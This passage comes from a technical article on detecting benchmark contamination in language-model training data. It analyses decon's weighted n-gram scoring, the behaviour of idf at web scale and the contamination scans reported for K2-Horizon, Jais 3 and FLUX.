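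Ettinger and colleagues also describe a length adjustment for the final score but give no formula for it. The adjustment lowers the scores of short items, based on the combined length of question, answer and passage, but leaves perfect scores unchanged. Multiplying a score by 0.8/r and comparing the result with 0.8 is the same as comparing the original score with r. Penalizing short texts can therefore be equivalent to setting a higher threshold for them. The printed formula most likely gives the threshold where it should give the penalty.

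### Combining question, answer and passage

The final score is a weighted average of the overlaps of the components. The weights depend on which components the item has:

| Item consists of | Question | Answer | Passage | Score if only the question is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.00 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Question, passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Question, answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.75 |
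| Question, answer, passage | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Before scoring the answer or the passage, decon checks whether the question overlap is high enough for the item to reach the required score. For a long item with a question and an answer, the required score is 0.8 and a perfect answer match contributes 0.25, so the question must contribute at least 0.55. The question has a weight of 0.75, so decon drops the item if its question overlap is below 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73.

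The weights shift when the question is short. If it has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, decon multiplies its weight by a confidence factor:

C = 0.5 + 0.5 × (number of distinct n-grams)/20

The Eiffel Tower question has seven words and therefore three 5-grams, which gives a factor of 0.575 and lowers its weight from 0.70 to 0.40. The answer and the passage share the remaining 0.60. Ettinger and colleagues say that the weight removed from the question goes to the components with higher confidence, but they give the formula only for questions, so the exact division is unclear. The division matters here because "1889" is poor evidence of contamination and the passage is somewhat better.

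"Where do you buy vegetables?" has a single 5-gram, and the question's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.39. The page of jumbled dialogue that contains this question scored 100% under plain overlap, but would now score 0.39 unless the benchmark's answer also appeared nearby.

The answer and passage count only if they are close to the matched question. Decon matches short answers by exact tokens and long ones by weighted n-gram overlap. It searches for the passage within a set distance of the question and allows gaps in the match. Developers can set cut-offs for these checks. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a report on a corpus of synthetic science texts, describes a decon scan that marked a document if either the answer overlap reached 60% and included matches on meaningful terms, or the passage overlap reached 40%.

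The last step compares the score with the threshold. *Jais 3* gives 0.8 as decon's default, and the configuration example for the Python version uses the same value. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the score by reading many matches and judging the balance between false alarms and misses, so 0.8 reflects their judgement on the data they used. AllenAI advises users to experiment with the settings on their own data.

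The table of weights conflicts with Ettinger and colleagues' stated principle that a strong match on an informative question is enough to call an item contaminated. When an item has both a question and an answer, the question contributes at most 0.75 to the score, which is below the threshold no matter how long and distinctive the question is. The confidence factor can only lower the question's weight.

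The same appendix also states that, for question-and-answer datasets, the answer must appear near the question, and the weights are consistent with this requirement. The more generous principle holds for items that consist only of a question and for items with a question and a passage but no answer. In the second case, the question alone scores 0.85, which is enough for any item of at least 43 tokens, and most items with a passage are longer. For an item with all three components, a copied question and passage score exactly the threshold of 0.80 without the answer.

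With the default settings, a web page that lists a benchmark's questions without the answers will probably escape detection. This gap matters less than it may seem to, because such a page gives a model no answers to memorise. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would close the gap for long items, unless decon also rejects any match where the answer is missing. The sentence about nearby answers doesn't make clear whether it does.

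### One item from start to finish

AllenAI gives an example that uses most of these rules. The item is a physics question about a lens with one flat face, which is coated in silver. It asks what type of mirror the coated lens is equivalent to and what its focal length is. The question has 28 words and the answer, "concave f 10 cm", has four.

The question contains 28 − 5 + 1 = 24 distinct 5-grams. If a page reproduces it word for word, a scan that looks up every fifth n-gram hits it at least four times. Any of these hits leads, through the expansion, to all 24 n-grams. The overlap is then 1 whatever their idfs are. With more than 20 distinct n-grams, the question keeps its full weight of 0.75. The item has 32 tokens in all, so under the length rule it needs a score of

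1 − 0.2 × (32 − 20)/30 = 0.92

If the correct answer follows the question, the score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1, and decon flags the page. If the answer does not appear near the question, the score is 0.75, and decon treats the page as clean.

The actual page in the example lies between these cases. The question is followed by two answer options, "convex f 20 c m" and "concave f 20 cm", and then a different problem. The correct answer is missing, but three of its four words are there. If decon counts each matching word, the answer overlap is 0.75 and the score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.94, just enough. If a short answer has to match completely, the score stays at 0.75. AllenAI presents the page as contamination that decon can locate, which suggests that it counts partial matches. But decon would also flag the page if a matching question were enough on its own, so the example doesn't show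 which rule it uses.

Now suppose somebody copies the question and the correct answer but writes "mirrored" instead of "silvered", so that five of the 24 n-grams no longer match. Assume the benchmarks hold 100,000 items, "of focal length 20 cm" occurs in ten of them, and the other 23 n-grams occur only in this one. With natural logarithms, the common n-gram has an idf of 9.2 and each of the others has 11.5. The weights of the matched n-grams sum to 18 × 11.5 + 9.2 = 216.2, and those of all 24 sum to 273.7, so the weighted overlap is 0.79. Plain overlap, 19 out of 24, is also 0.79, because nearly all the n-grams are equally rare.

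| What the page contains | Question overlap | Answer overlap | Score | Flagged at 0.92? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Question with two wrong options | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Question with one word changed, and correct answer | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.84 | No |
| Question, no answer nearby | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | No |

The third row is the most troubling because the page contains both the question and its answer, yet decon would fail to flag it because of one synonym. Decon does flag the page in the second row, which doesn't contain the answer. The length rule causes the miss in the third row, since a score of 0.84 would be enough for an item of 50 tokens or more. These figures assume that the required score follows the printed curve for the item's total length. Real token counts would be slightly higher than 32, but the outcome would change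 only at 44 tokens, where the required score falls to 0.84.

### Edits and the length of the n-grams

How much damage a changed word does depends on n. An item of m words has m − n + 1 n-grams, and a word in the middle belongs to n of them. After one change, the share that survives is

(m − 2n + 1) / (m − n + 1)

For an item of 30 words, the effect looks like this:

| n-gram length | n-grams in the item | Left after changing word 15 | Left after changing words 10 and 20 |
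|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 21 (81%) | 16 (62%) |
| 8 | 23 | 15 (65%) | 7 (30%) |
| 13 | 18 | 5 (28%) | 0 (0%) |

Longer n-grams make the score more sensitive to changed words, because each change breaks more n-grams and the item has fewer to begin with. A change near the beginning or end of the item breaks fewer n-grams, because fewer contain that word, and changing the first word breaks only one.

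For a given threshold on the share of matching n-grams, fewer edits are enough to avoid detection when n is larger. A long question with no separate answer can lose 20% of its weight and still be flagged. If its n-grams are equally rare, that allows about one changed word in 25 with 5-grams, one in 40 with the 8-grams used for *Jais 3*, and one in 65 with 13-grams. When the item has an answer and the page contains it, the question can lose 27%, or about one changed word in 19 with 5-grams.

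Decon can use 5-grams, even though n-grams that short often match by accident, because one match only starts the expansion. The score then requires most of the other 5-grams to be present too. A rule that flagged a document for a single match could not use n-grams this short.

Unlike decon, GPT-3's filter used long n-grams and treated a single match as enough for removal. This made it more tolerant of edits than the table suggests. If one word in the middle of the 30-word item is changed, five of its 13-grams remain, and GPT-3's rule needs only one. Decon still finds 81% of the 5-grams, but it misses the copy because a 30-token item that consists only of a question has to reach a score of 0.93.

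Decon raises fewer false alarms than GPT-3's rule, since a shared exam phrase or a quoted sentence is rarely enough to reach 0.8. It can also find questions of fewer than 13 words, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower, which contain no 13-gram for GPT-3's rule to match. But it is no better at catching heavily edited copies of long questions. To leave no 13-gram intact, an editor has to change at least one word in every 13. Changes at that rate break about 38% of the 5-grams, which also puts the question below decon's threshold, even with a perfect answer next to it.

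## What happens to document frequencies in web-scale corpora

In theory, an n-gram's rarity weight depends on the probability that an unrelated document contains it. The training corpus is the natural place to estimate this probability, but decon appears to count n-grams across benchmark items instead, which avoids a pass over the corpus. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how informative corpus counts are, and in very large corpora they are less informative than the theory assumes.

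### Most long n-grams are equally rare

Weighting changes a score only when an item's n-grams differ in rarity, and longer n-grams differ less. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) counted all sequences of up to five words in 976 billion words of English web text. The table compares their results with counts that Google published for about a trillion words of web text. Google kept only n-grams that occurred at least 40 times, and *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses with Structured and Web-based Language Models* (2021) reports how many it kept.

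| n | Distinct n-grams (Buck and colleagues) | Average occurrences of each | n-grams with at least 40 occurrences (Google) | Google's number as a share of the distinct n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.3 billion | 64 | 0.31 billion | 2.0% |
| 3 | 61.9 billion | 16 | 0.98 billion | 1.6% |
| 4 | 156.8 billion | 6.2 | 1.3 billion | 0.8% |
| 5 | 263.7 billion | 3.7 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% |

The average 5-gram occurred fewer than four times, and most were rarer than that, because a few very common phrases raise the average. Only about one 5-gram in 200 seems to occur at least 40 times. This figure comes from a rough comparison of two different corpora, and the true share is probably lower, since Google did not remove duplicate text.

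For detecting contamination, it is more useful to know how many of a new text's n-grams a corpus already contains. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched The Pile for n-grams from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its cut-off date. About 5% of the 2-grams were missing, compared with 98% of the 10-grams. If one of these texts were added to the corpus, 98% of its 10-grams would have a document frequency of exactly 1 and therefore the same idf.

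*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) analyses ten corpora used to train models. An earlier version (2023) reports that 554 million words occur only once in one of these corpora, a collection of image captions, but that they make up just 1.8% of its text.

When nearly all of an item's n-grams are equally rare, weighting them by idf barely changes the overlap score. The Pile has about 211 million documents, so a 10-gram found in one document has an idf of 19.2 and one found in 1,000 has an idf of 12.3. Suppose a test item has 98 10-grams that each appear in one document and two that each appear in 1,000. A page that contains only 49 of the 98 rarer ones has a plain overlap of 49.0% and a weighted overlap of 49.4%.

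The 5-grams that decon uses are close to the length at which counts stop being informative. Merrill and colleagues measured, at each position in the new texts, the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurred in The Pile. These runs averaged 4.74 tokens, so many 5-grams of a new text have occurred before and many have not. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit from matching the 20 million most frequent n-grams of a training corpus against Wikipedia text. Raising the maximum n-gram length from two tokens to four lengthened the average match, but raising it further, up to eight, made little difference.

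This levelling of the counts, or saturation, is not entirely bad. If 10-grams hardly ever recur by chance, a shared 10-gram is already good evidence of copying and needs no weight. Merrill and colleagues estimated that almost every run of 23 or more tokens in an uncontaminated text should be new. They found that 25% of the documents in The Pile's validation set, which developers hold back for testing, shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and took this as a sign of contamination.

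The exceptions are long pieces of boilerplate. Merrill and colleagues found a 64-token run from the Apache software licence 45,000 times in The Pile, and a list of Linux sound files 213,000 times. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the corpus, reports about 180,000 occurrences of a line from forum software, "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below". *Computing n-Gram Statistics in MapReduce* (2012) lists recipe ingredients, chess openings, spam and error messages among the runs of a hundred words or more that occurred over ten times in a collection of newspaper articles and another of web pages. For long n-grams, weighting does little beyond discounting such boilerplate.

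### What the logarithm does to large counts

The discount is weaker than the counts might suggest. Dividing the idf of an n-gram by the idf of one that occurs in a single document gives its relative weight:

relative weight = 1 − log df / log N

The larger the collection, the less a given document frequency lowers the weight. The table compares a collection of 100,000 documents with one of 252.6 billion, the size of the initial pool of Common Crawl pages for Olmo 3. (Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages.)

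| Document frequency | idf among 100,000 documents | Relative weight | idf among 252.6 billion documents | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 100% | 26.3 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 80% | 24.0 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 40% | 19.3 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 12.4 | 47% |
| 1,000,000,000 | – | – | 5.5 | 21% |

A phrase found on a million pages thus keeps almost half the weight of a phrase found on one. Real boilerplate behaves the same way. Elazar and colleagues list "You can follow any responses to this entry through the", a blog notice, among the ten most common 10-grams in C4, a web corpus of 365 million documents. It occurs 752,000 times. Even if every occurrence is on a different page, the phrase has an idf of 6.2 and a relative weight of 31%.

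In the earlier example of a million documents, the item had twelve template n-grams and eight distinctive ones, and a page with only the template had a plain overlap of 0.60 and a weighted overlap of 0.27. If each template n-gram instead occurs on a million of the 252.6 billion pages, and each distinctive one on a single page, the weighted overlap is 0.42. Weighting then lowers the score by 0.18, compared with 0.33 in the smaller corpus.

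The logarithm is not wrong about the probability. A phrase on a million of 252.6 billion pages really is rare, and a page picked at random has only 1 chance in 252,600 of containing it. But a scan reads every page, so it will meet all million of them. Suppose the collection holds one real copy of the item. Before any match, the odds that a given page is the copy are about 1 to N. A match on the phrase x multiplies the odds by N/df(x), which in logarithms gives

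log odds = −log N + idf(x) = −log df(x)

N cancels out, so a page that matches only on this phrase has odds of one to a million of being the copy, however large the rest of the web is. Weighted overlap doesn't correct for the size of the search, so the relative difference between its weights for a phrase on one page and a phrase on a million pages shrinks as the collection grows.

Steeper weights, such as 1/df, would restore the contrast but make scores very sensitive to small errors in the counts. If a count of 1 should have been 2, 1/df is wrong by a factor of two, while idf changes by less than 3% in the largest collection above. This tolerance is useful because document counts contain many errors.

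### Leaked items raise their own counts

A leak raises the document frequencies that a scan would use to find it. If a thousand websites copy a test question, even its most distinctive phrases have a document frequency of at least 1,000, as a stock phrase might.

Hard cut-offs are affected most, because a rule like GPT-3's limit of ten documents excludes the items that have leaked most widely. These are the items most important to detect, since models memorise repeated text more readily.

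Weighted overlap still detects a verbatim copy, which scores 1 under any positive weights, but the scores of partial matches change. The next table uses the earlier item with 20 n-grams in a collection of a million documents and adds 1,000 copies of the whole item to the counts. The idf of the distinctive n-grams falls from 12 to 6.9, while the idf of the template n-grams, which were already on about 50,000 pages, stays just under 3.

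| What the page contains | Plain overlap | Weighted overlap before the leak | Weighted overlap with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template only | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| The distinctive part only | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| The whole item, with one template word changed | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| The whole item, with one distinctive word changed | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| The whole item, word for word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

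When copies of a benchmark item leak into the corpus, the idfs of its rarest n-grams fall the most, so every partial score moves towards plain overlap. A page that quotes only the distinctive part scores lower and is harder to find, while a page that contains only the template scores higher. An edited copy whose distinctive part has changed also becomes slightly easier to find. If all of the item's n-grams were equally rare before the leak, their idfs would fall equally and no score would change. The effect would be stronger if people had copied only the most distinctive sentence, for instance because papers quote it as an example of the benchmark.

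The web contains enough benchmark text for this to matter. The published version of Infini-gram mini, a search index by Xu and colleagues, covers 83 terabytes, up from 46 in the earlier version. They used it to check 24 benchmarks and found nontrivial contamination in 12. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 17 terabytes, 28.4% of the sampled MMLU questions and 34.1% of those from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, were dirty (at least 80% matched).

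Xu and colleagues then had a language model classify the dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format and 10.9% without any answer. In an unfiltered crawl from January 2025, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. The document frequencies for such items would therefore include the copies a scan is supposed to find.

### One phrase, many counts

Removing duplicates before counting seems the obvious remedy, and it changes the counts substantially. Elazar and colleagues found that 139 million of The Pile's 211 million documents belong to groups of identical texts, partly because its designers deliberately included some sources more than once. Keeping one document from each group would reduce the corpus to 136 million documents. In RedPajama, another training corpus, about half of the documents are duplicates. Buck and colleagues removed repeated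 lines instead of whole documents and lost about 80% of their English text. *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that removing duplicate documents cut 29 gigabytes of Icelandic web text to 8.6, and removing repeated groups of three lines cut it to 4.9.

Deduplication corrects the counts of copied test items, but it can make real boilerplate look rare. The most common duplicate in OSCAR, a web corpus of 432 million documents, is a notice telling visitors to register before they log in. Elazar and colleagues counted 1.8 million identical copies. Deduplication leaves one copy, which raises the idf of a phrase that occurs only in this notice from 5.5 to 19.9, the highest possible. Removing repeated lines could also raise the idf of an exam instruction printed on its own line. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks removing text that ought to appear repeatedly.

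Removing exact duplicates leaves near-copies in the corpus. C4 has no identical documents, yet it contains a blog notice 752,000 times, along with groups of pages that a telephone directory site generated from one template. Copied test questions can survive deduplication in the same way.

Counts also depend on the date of the crawl. Xu and colleagues searched successive Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 separately. In three consecutive snapshots, the share of dirty GSM8K questions went from 0.7% to 74.2% and then to 7.3%. For SQuAD passages, it rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between the first two snapshots of the year and had fallen to 1.5% by the fourth. These jumps are too large to reflect gradual copying across the web. A single page that reproduces most of a test set would be enough to cause one, since the method counts a string as found even if it occurs only once. If a developer pools snapshots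 without removing repeats, that page adds one to the document frequency each time it is crawled.

Published contamination figures for the same benchmark and corpus can differ. The paper gives a dirty rate of 5.0% for GSM8K in DCLM-baseline, while Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, the project's public results page, gives 0.4%.

The mix of languages affects idf because N includes pages in every language. In the data that Buck and colleagues used, English made up 55% of the text from the 2012 crawl and 80% of the text from 2013, while German fell from 4.5% to 1.2%. If a German phrase was equally common within German text in both years, the share of all documents containing it fell by a factor of almost four, which adds about 1.3 to its idf. For Japanese, which fell from 3.1% to 0.14%, the increase is about 3.1. A multilingual benchmark would need separate counts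 for each language.

What counts as an n-gram depends on tokenisation. *The Pile* reports 0.23 tokens per byte for web text and 0.44 for program code from GitHub. Five tokens therefore cover about 22 characters of web text but only 11 of code, which makes token 5-grams in code more likely to match by chance. Counts also differ between tools that treat capitals and punctuation differently. Decon lowercases everything, whereas Infini-gram mini matches the exact characters, including capitals.

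The meaning of "document" varies between corpora. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that C4's documents average 486 tokens, while LM1B, a collection of news text, treats each of its 30 million sentences as a separate example. When each document is a single sentence, an n-gram's document frequency is almost the same as its number of occurrences.

Counting n-grams in a sample takes less work but misses many of the rare ones. An n-gram found in ten documents of the full corpus has a 90% chance of not appearing in a 1% sample. Its idf is then undefined, because the formula divides by zero, and the tool has to assign it an arbitrary maximum. Leaving out low counts, as Google did, has a similar effect, since an n-gram missing from the table could have occurred anywhere from 0 to 39 times. The logarithm in the idf formula limits how much this uncertainty affects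 the weights. In a collection of 252.6 billion documents, raising a count from 1 to 39 lowers the weight by only 14% of the maximum.

### The cost of exact counts

Modern corpora contain too many distinct n-grams to store a count for each. *Infini-gram* (2024), the paper on the predecessor of Infini-gram mini, estimates that 5 trillion tokens in 6 billion documents contain at least 2 quadrillion distinct n-grams of all lengths. Elazar and colleagues instead stored approximate counts in a table of limited size, where different n-grams can share a slot and its count. This sharing makes rare n-grams look more common than they are, and the errors grow with n because there are more distinct n-grams to fit in.

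An index avoids the problem by computing counts only on request. Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, a data structure common in genetics. It is based on a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a string form one block in this list, and the length of the block is the string's count. The FM-index stores the list in a compressed form that it can also use to rebuild the text.

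The index is 44% the size of the corpus, while earlier systems needed 2 to 29 times as much space as the text. Storing an index of the whole internet with those earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month, according to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington department where the project began. Xu and colleagues indexed their 83 terabytes in 99 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and say that 137 such machines could have done it in 19 hours. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days.

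However, these are counts of occurrences. To find the document frequency, the system has to locate each occurrence in the text and look up which document contains it. It stores the position of only every 32nd entry in the sorted list and must reconstruct the others step by step. This is manageable for a phrase that occurs five times but very slow for one that occurs a million times, so document frequency is hardest to obtain for the common phrases that weighting is meant to discount.

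Occurrence counts are still the usual substitute for document frequencies. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) uses Infini-gram mini to measure how much of a song or book a corpus contains, and defines frequency as the total number of occurrences across all documents. It ignores matches of fewer than five words as coincidence.

Using occurrence counts in place of document frequency changes idf little for ordinary text. The word "boycott", which clusters strongly, occurred about 1,000 times in 676 news stories, so this lowers its idf by only 0.4. A test question will rarely appear twice on one page. The error is much larger for repeated symbols. Elazar and colleagues found a run of ten dashes 3.64 billion times in The Pile, or about 17 times per document, because a long line of dashes contains many overlapping runs of ten. Putting this count into the idf formula gives a weight of −2.8,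 but true document frequency can never give a negative weight.

Some developers can now use published counts. In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) counted n-grams of up to six tokens across Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The largest table they built from these counts takes up 797 gigabytes, even without rare n-grams. The n-gram lengths would suit decon, but the counts would fit only if decon split text into the same tokens. They are also counts of occurrences rather than documents, and they include any leaked benchmark items.

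Contamination scans also have an option that takes less computation, since they need counts only for n-grams that occur in a benchmark. A tool could read the corpus once to count the documents containing each of these n-grams, then again to score matches. At the 34 microseconds per document that AllenAI reports for decon, one pass over 252.6 billion documents would take about 100 days on one machine. The counting pass would take longer, because it could not skip n-grams as decon does. Many machines can share the work, but the counting pass would still more than double the scan's total computation.

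### Counting among benchmark items

Counting document frequencies across the evaluation items takes seconds, and duplicates on the web do not affect the counts. If only one item contains a question, its document frequency is 1 even if there are a thousand copies on the web. The next table compares the relative weights of three invented phrases under the two methods, assuming 252.6 billion web pages and 100,000 benchmark items.

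| Phrase | Web pages | Benchmark items | Weight from web counts | Weight from item counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exam template | 1,000,000 | 500 | 47% | 46% |
| A famous quotation in one item | 1,000,000 | 1 | 47% | 100% |
| A distinctive sentence from a widely copied item | 1,000 | 1 | 74% | 100% |

The two methods give the template almost the same weight. Item counts work better for the copied sentence, which should get full weight, and worse for the quotation, which many people could have taken from the same source. Item counts don't show whether a phrase that is rare among test items is common on the web. Scripture is a typical example, and the scan for Jais 3 did find canonical religious text.

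This weakness can change a result. Suppose a question has 16 n-grams from a famous quotation and four in the benchmark's own words. A page that contains only the quotation scores 0.80, decon's default threshold, with item counts, but 0.65 with web counts. Such questions are probably uncommon, because decon scores the passage separately and a quotation seldom makes up most of the question itself.

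Web counts would not help with very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which contains only one 5-gram, because the weight of a single 5-gram cannot change the score.

Item counts also lower the weight of wording that many items in one benchmark share. This is useful for stock phrases, but sometimes the shared wording is the substance of the problem. In a benchmark of 1,000 arithmetic problems that differ only in their names and numbers, the sentences that set up the calculation would get low weights, and the names and numbers would get high ones. A page that copied a problem but changed the numbers would get a low score, even though it teaches a model how to solve the original.

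The weights also depend on which benchmarks a developer loads. If a developer loads only 1,000 questions from a law exam and a phrase occurs in 200 of them, its relative weight is 23%. If those questions are part of a pool of 100,000 items and the phrase occurs nowhere else, the weight rises to 54%. Adding an unrelated benchmark can therefore change whether a page counts as a copy of one already loaded.

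A developer could avoid some of these problems by counting document frequencies in a web corpus older than the benchmark, which cannot contain leaks from it. Xu and colleagues found no dirty questions from GSM8K, GPQA or AIME 2024 in The Pile, whose text ends in 2020. The method works less well for benchmarks assembled from existing exams, such as MMLU, where 13.2% of the sampled questions were already dirty in The Pile. An older corpus would also not fix saturation or the effect of the logarithm, so it would help mainly in cases like the question built around a quotation.

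## What weighted scans find in real training data

Several teams have run decon on their own training data and published what it flagged. They chose settings and reviewed matches to get clean benchmark scores, not to test rarity weighting. Their counts are therefore good evidence of where copies of test questions appear in a modern corpus, but much weaker evidence of how much the weighting contributes to detection.

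### Where the K2-Horizon scan found copies

The largest scan, in *K2-Horizon*, covers a pre-training corpus of about 22 trillion tokens, nearly half of it synthetic. The developers raised decon's n-gram length from 5 tokens to 8 to require a longer overlap, and set the threshold for removing a document at a score of 0.85. They scanned all their data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. For two of these, GSM8K and the school science test ARC, they counted only matches with the test questions. Copies of the other benchmarks presumably remain in the data, which matters to anyone who tests the released models on them.

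The developers removed 88,625 documents, which accounted for 197,149 matches. Each match pairs one training document with one benchmark item. Two datasets they had not finished cleaning account for another 12,616 matches in 8,462 documents.

MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro account for 84.6% of the matches. The developers list 66,296 removed documents for MMLU and 32,728 for MMLU-Pro. The sum exceeds the total number of removed documents by 10,399, so at least that many documents matched both benchmarks. Because MMLU-Pro reuses many MMLU questions, a single copied question can count twice.

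About two thirds of the removed documents come from four datasets. Two are web text and one is public instruction data, where contamination would be expected. The fourth is synthetic. For each of a large set of questions, the developers retrieved eight documents from their own corpus and asked a model to write a data science text based on them. Some retrieved pages may have contained test questions that the model copied, but *K2-Horizon* does not trace the matches back to their source.

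The number of matches per document helps distinguish bulk copies from single ones. Documents that matched GSM8K contained 5.4 of its test questions on average, and the 32 documents that matched a set of questions about causal judgement had almost 18 matches each. These documents probably reproduce large parts of a test set. Documents that matched problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, had almost exactly one match each.

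In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, at most 0.01% of documents were contaminated. Even a rate this low can inflate a benchmark score, because the score depends on how many of the benchmark's questions leaked. Decon's *Evaluation Dataset Management*, a page of the tool's documentation, lists 63,432 index entries for MMLU, one for each answer option, which makes 15,858 questions with four options each. The K2-Horizon corpus had 117,227 matches with MMLU, over seven times the number of questions. These could be copies of nearly every question or thousands of copies of a few, and the developers do not report how many different questions matched.

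The separate entries for answer options also complicate the counts, because a page that reprints a question with all four options can produce four matches. *K2-Horizon* has only 1.8 MMLU matches per document, so either its developers indexed only the correct answers or most of the pages give a single option. A page can also match perfectly without containing the correct answer, if it gives the question and a wrong option. This may be the simplest explanation of why decon flags the silvered lens page, since one of the printed options, "concave f 20 cm", could have its own entry.

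No document matched the 2025 AIME problems or GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science test. The corpus could still contain questions from either, since the scan would miss a page that quotes a question without its answer.

### Scripture and poetry in Jais 3

*Jais 3* describes adapting the K2-Horizon models to Arabic and scanning the new training data with decon at its default threshold of 0.8. The Jais 3 and K2-Horizon teams share an institute and a tool, so their results are not independent, but the Arabic data raised problems that were not reported for the K2-Horizon scan.

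Spelling was a problem because Arabic writers often omit vowel marks and use several forms of the same letter, so two copies of a sentence may differ in almost every word. The developers converted these variants to one form in both the benchmarks and the training data. They also counted tokens with their own tokenizer, which uses 1.86 tokens per Arabic word. A common tokenizer designed mainly for English uses 4.17, so an 8-token n-gram would cover less than two words.

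They also checked how often decon should sample. By default it looks up every tenth n-gram, and with 8-token n-grams this guarantees a hit only on copied passages of at least 17 tokens. In their index, 7.61% of the entries were too short to guarantee a hit. Looking up every third n-gram reduced this to zero. *K2-Horizon* does not list the sampling interval among its changes to decon. If it kept the default, its scan may have missed some copies of short questions.

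The main scan covered 149.4 million documents for continual pretraining, in which an existing model trains on new text. Decon matched 111,089 of them to benchmark items. The developers reviewed those items and set aside the ones whose text was not specific to the benchmark. These contained verses of the Quran, hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did) or standard instructions. One such item matched 11,485 documents. The developers then removed the 15,689 documents that matched at least one of the remaining items. The other 95,400, or 86% of the matches, stayed in the training data.

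Despite the weighting, Decon's raw count was therefore seven times the number of documents that the developers considered contaminated, partly because counts among benchmark items don't reflect how common a verse is elsewhere. Counting in the training data would have been only a limited help, because an n-gram found in 11,485 of 149.4 million documents still has half the weight of one found in a single document. If 19 of a question's 20 n-grams come from a verse that common and the last is unique to the question, a page that quotes only the verse has a weighted overlap of 0.91.

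If the question consists entirely of the verse, the overlap is 1 under any weights, because rarity weights can only discount the common part of a question relative to the rest. This can easily happen in tests of literature or religion, where a question may give a line of verse and ask who wrote it. The overlap in this scan was concentrated in poetry benchmarks.

The number of documents that an item matches is a better warning sign, but a widely copied test question also matches many documents, so someone still has to read the text and recognise it. Reviewing benchmark items instead of training documents makes this practical, because one decision about a verse resolves thousands of matches.

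The scan of the cooldown data, a small curated set for the end of pretraining, looks much more precise. Decon flagged 1,955 of 4.3 million documents, and the developers kept 3 as false positives after individual review. The other 1,952 were not necessarily all leaks. *Jais 3* reports that about half of the matches in Arabic Wikipedia were religious text that both the article and the benchmark item quoted. A second scan of the cleaned data flagged only the 3 documents kept on review, so the developers must have removed the articles with shared quotations too, unless they had already dropped those benchmark items from the index. A team that wants clean scores may readily accept losing some encyclopedia articles, but in that case the number of documents it keeps reflects its caution rather than decon's error rate.

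This scan also could not check HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning), ARC or DROP, because the files with their questions were not available. These benchmarks most needed checking, because one of the cooldown datasets consists of their training questions with written explanations. The developers state that they used only the training splits, which is acceptable practice, but the scan could not confirm that the dataset contained no test questions.

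### Why the rates differ so much

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) report using decon to scan a web corpus of about 62 million documents and 60 billion tokens against nine benchmarks. They removed 243 documents, which matched 517 benchmark entries, and call the contamination negligible. MMLU again had the most matching documents, with 117. AllenAI's sample run, on 30 gigabytes of web text, flagged 1,851 documents with 7,699 matches. SciQ, a set of science exam questions, accounted for 652 of those documents and MMLU for 278.

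The table compares these results with those of *Jais 3*, including its scan of fine-tuning data (example conversations that teach a model how to respond).

| Scan | Documents scanned | Documents flagged or removed | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3, continual pretraining, before review | 149.4 million | 111,089 | 744 |
| Jais 3, continual pretraining, after review | 149.4 million | 15,689 | 105 |
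| Jais 3, cooldown | 4.3 million | 1,955 | 455 |
| Jais 3, fine-tuning | 33.1 million | 3,272 | 99 |
| FLUX | 62 million | 243 | 4 |
| Decon's sample run | 5.2 million | 1,851 | 359 |

The highest rate is almost 200 times the lowest, and different benchmarks explain only part of the gap. For MMLU alone, the sample run flagged 54 documents per million and FLUX flagged 1.9. Gowtham and colleagues give neither their threshold nor their n-gram length, so stricter settings may explain the lower rate. Prior cleaning may also have reduced it. They write that they scanned before filtering and deduplication, but they trained their largest model on the same number of tokens, 60 billion, so the scan may have covered only text that remained after both steps. Document length also matters, because longer documents have more room for a test question, and in the Jais 3 data average length varies about 130-fold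 between datasets.

A low rate per document can also reflect the size of the corpus. The 322 MMLU entries matched in FLUX represent at most 322 questions, or 2% of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues found 28.4% of the benchmark dirty in DCLM-baseline, but that corpus is roughly sixty times as large, so each question has far more chances to appear. Their test was also more lenient, since it accepted pieces of a question from anywhere in the corpus and did not require the answer. Neither figure is wrong, but someone who saw only the FLUX result might conclude that filtered web text contains hardly any test questions.

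### Counts that are too high and too low

Reports on other corpora suggest that a flag count is not a reliable upper or lower limit on the number of copies.

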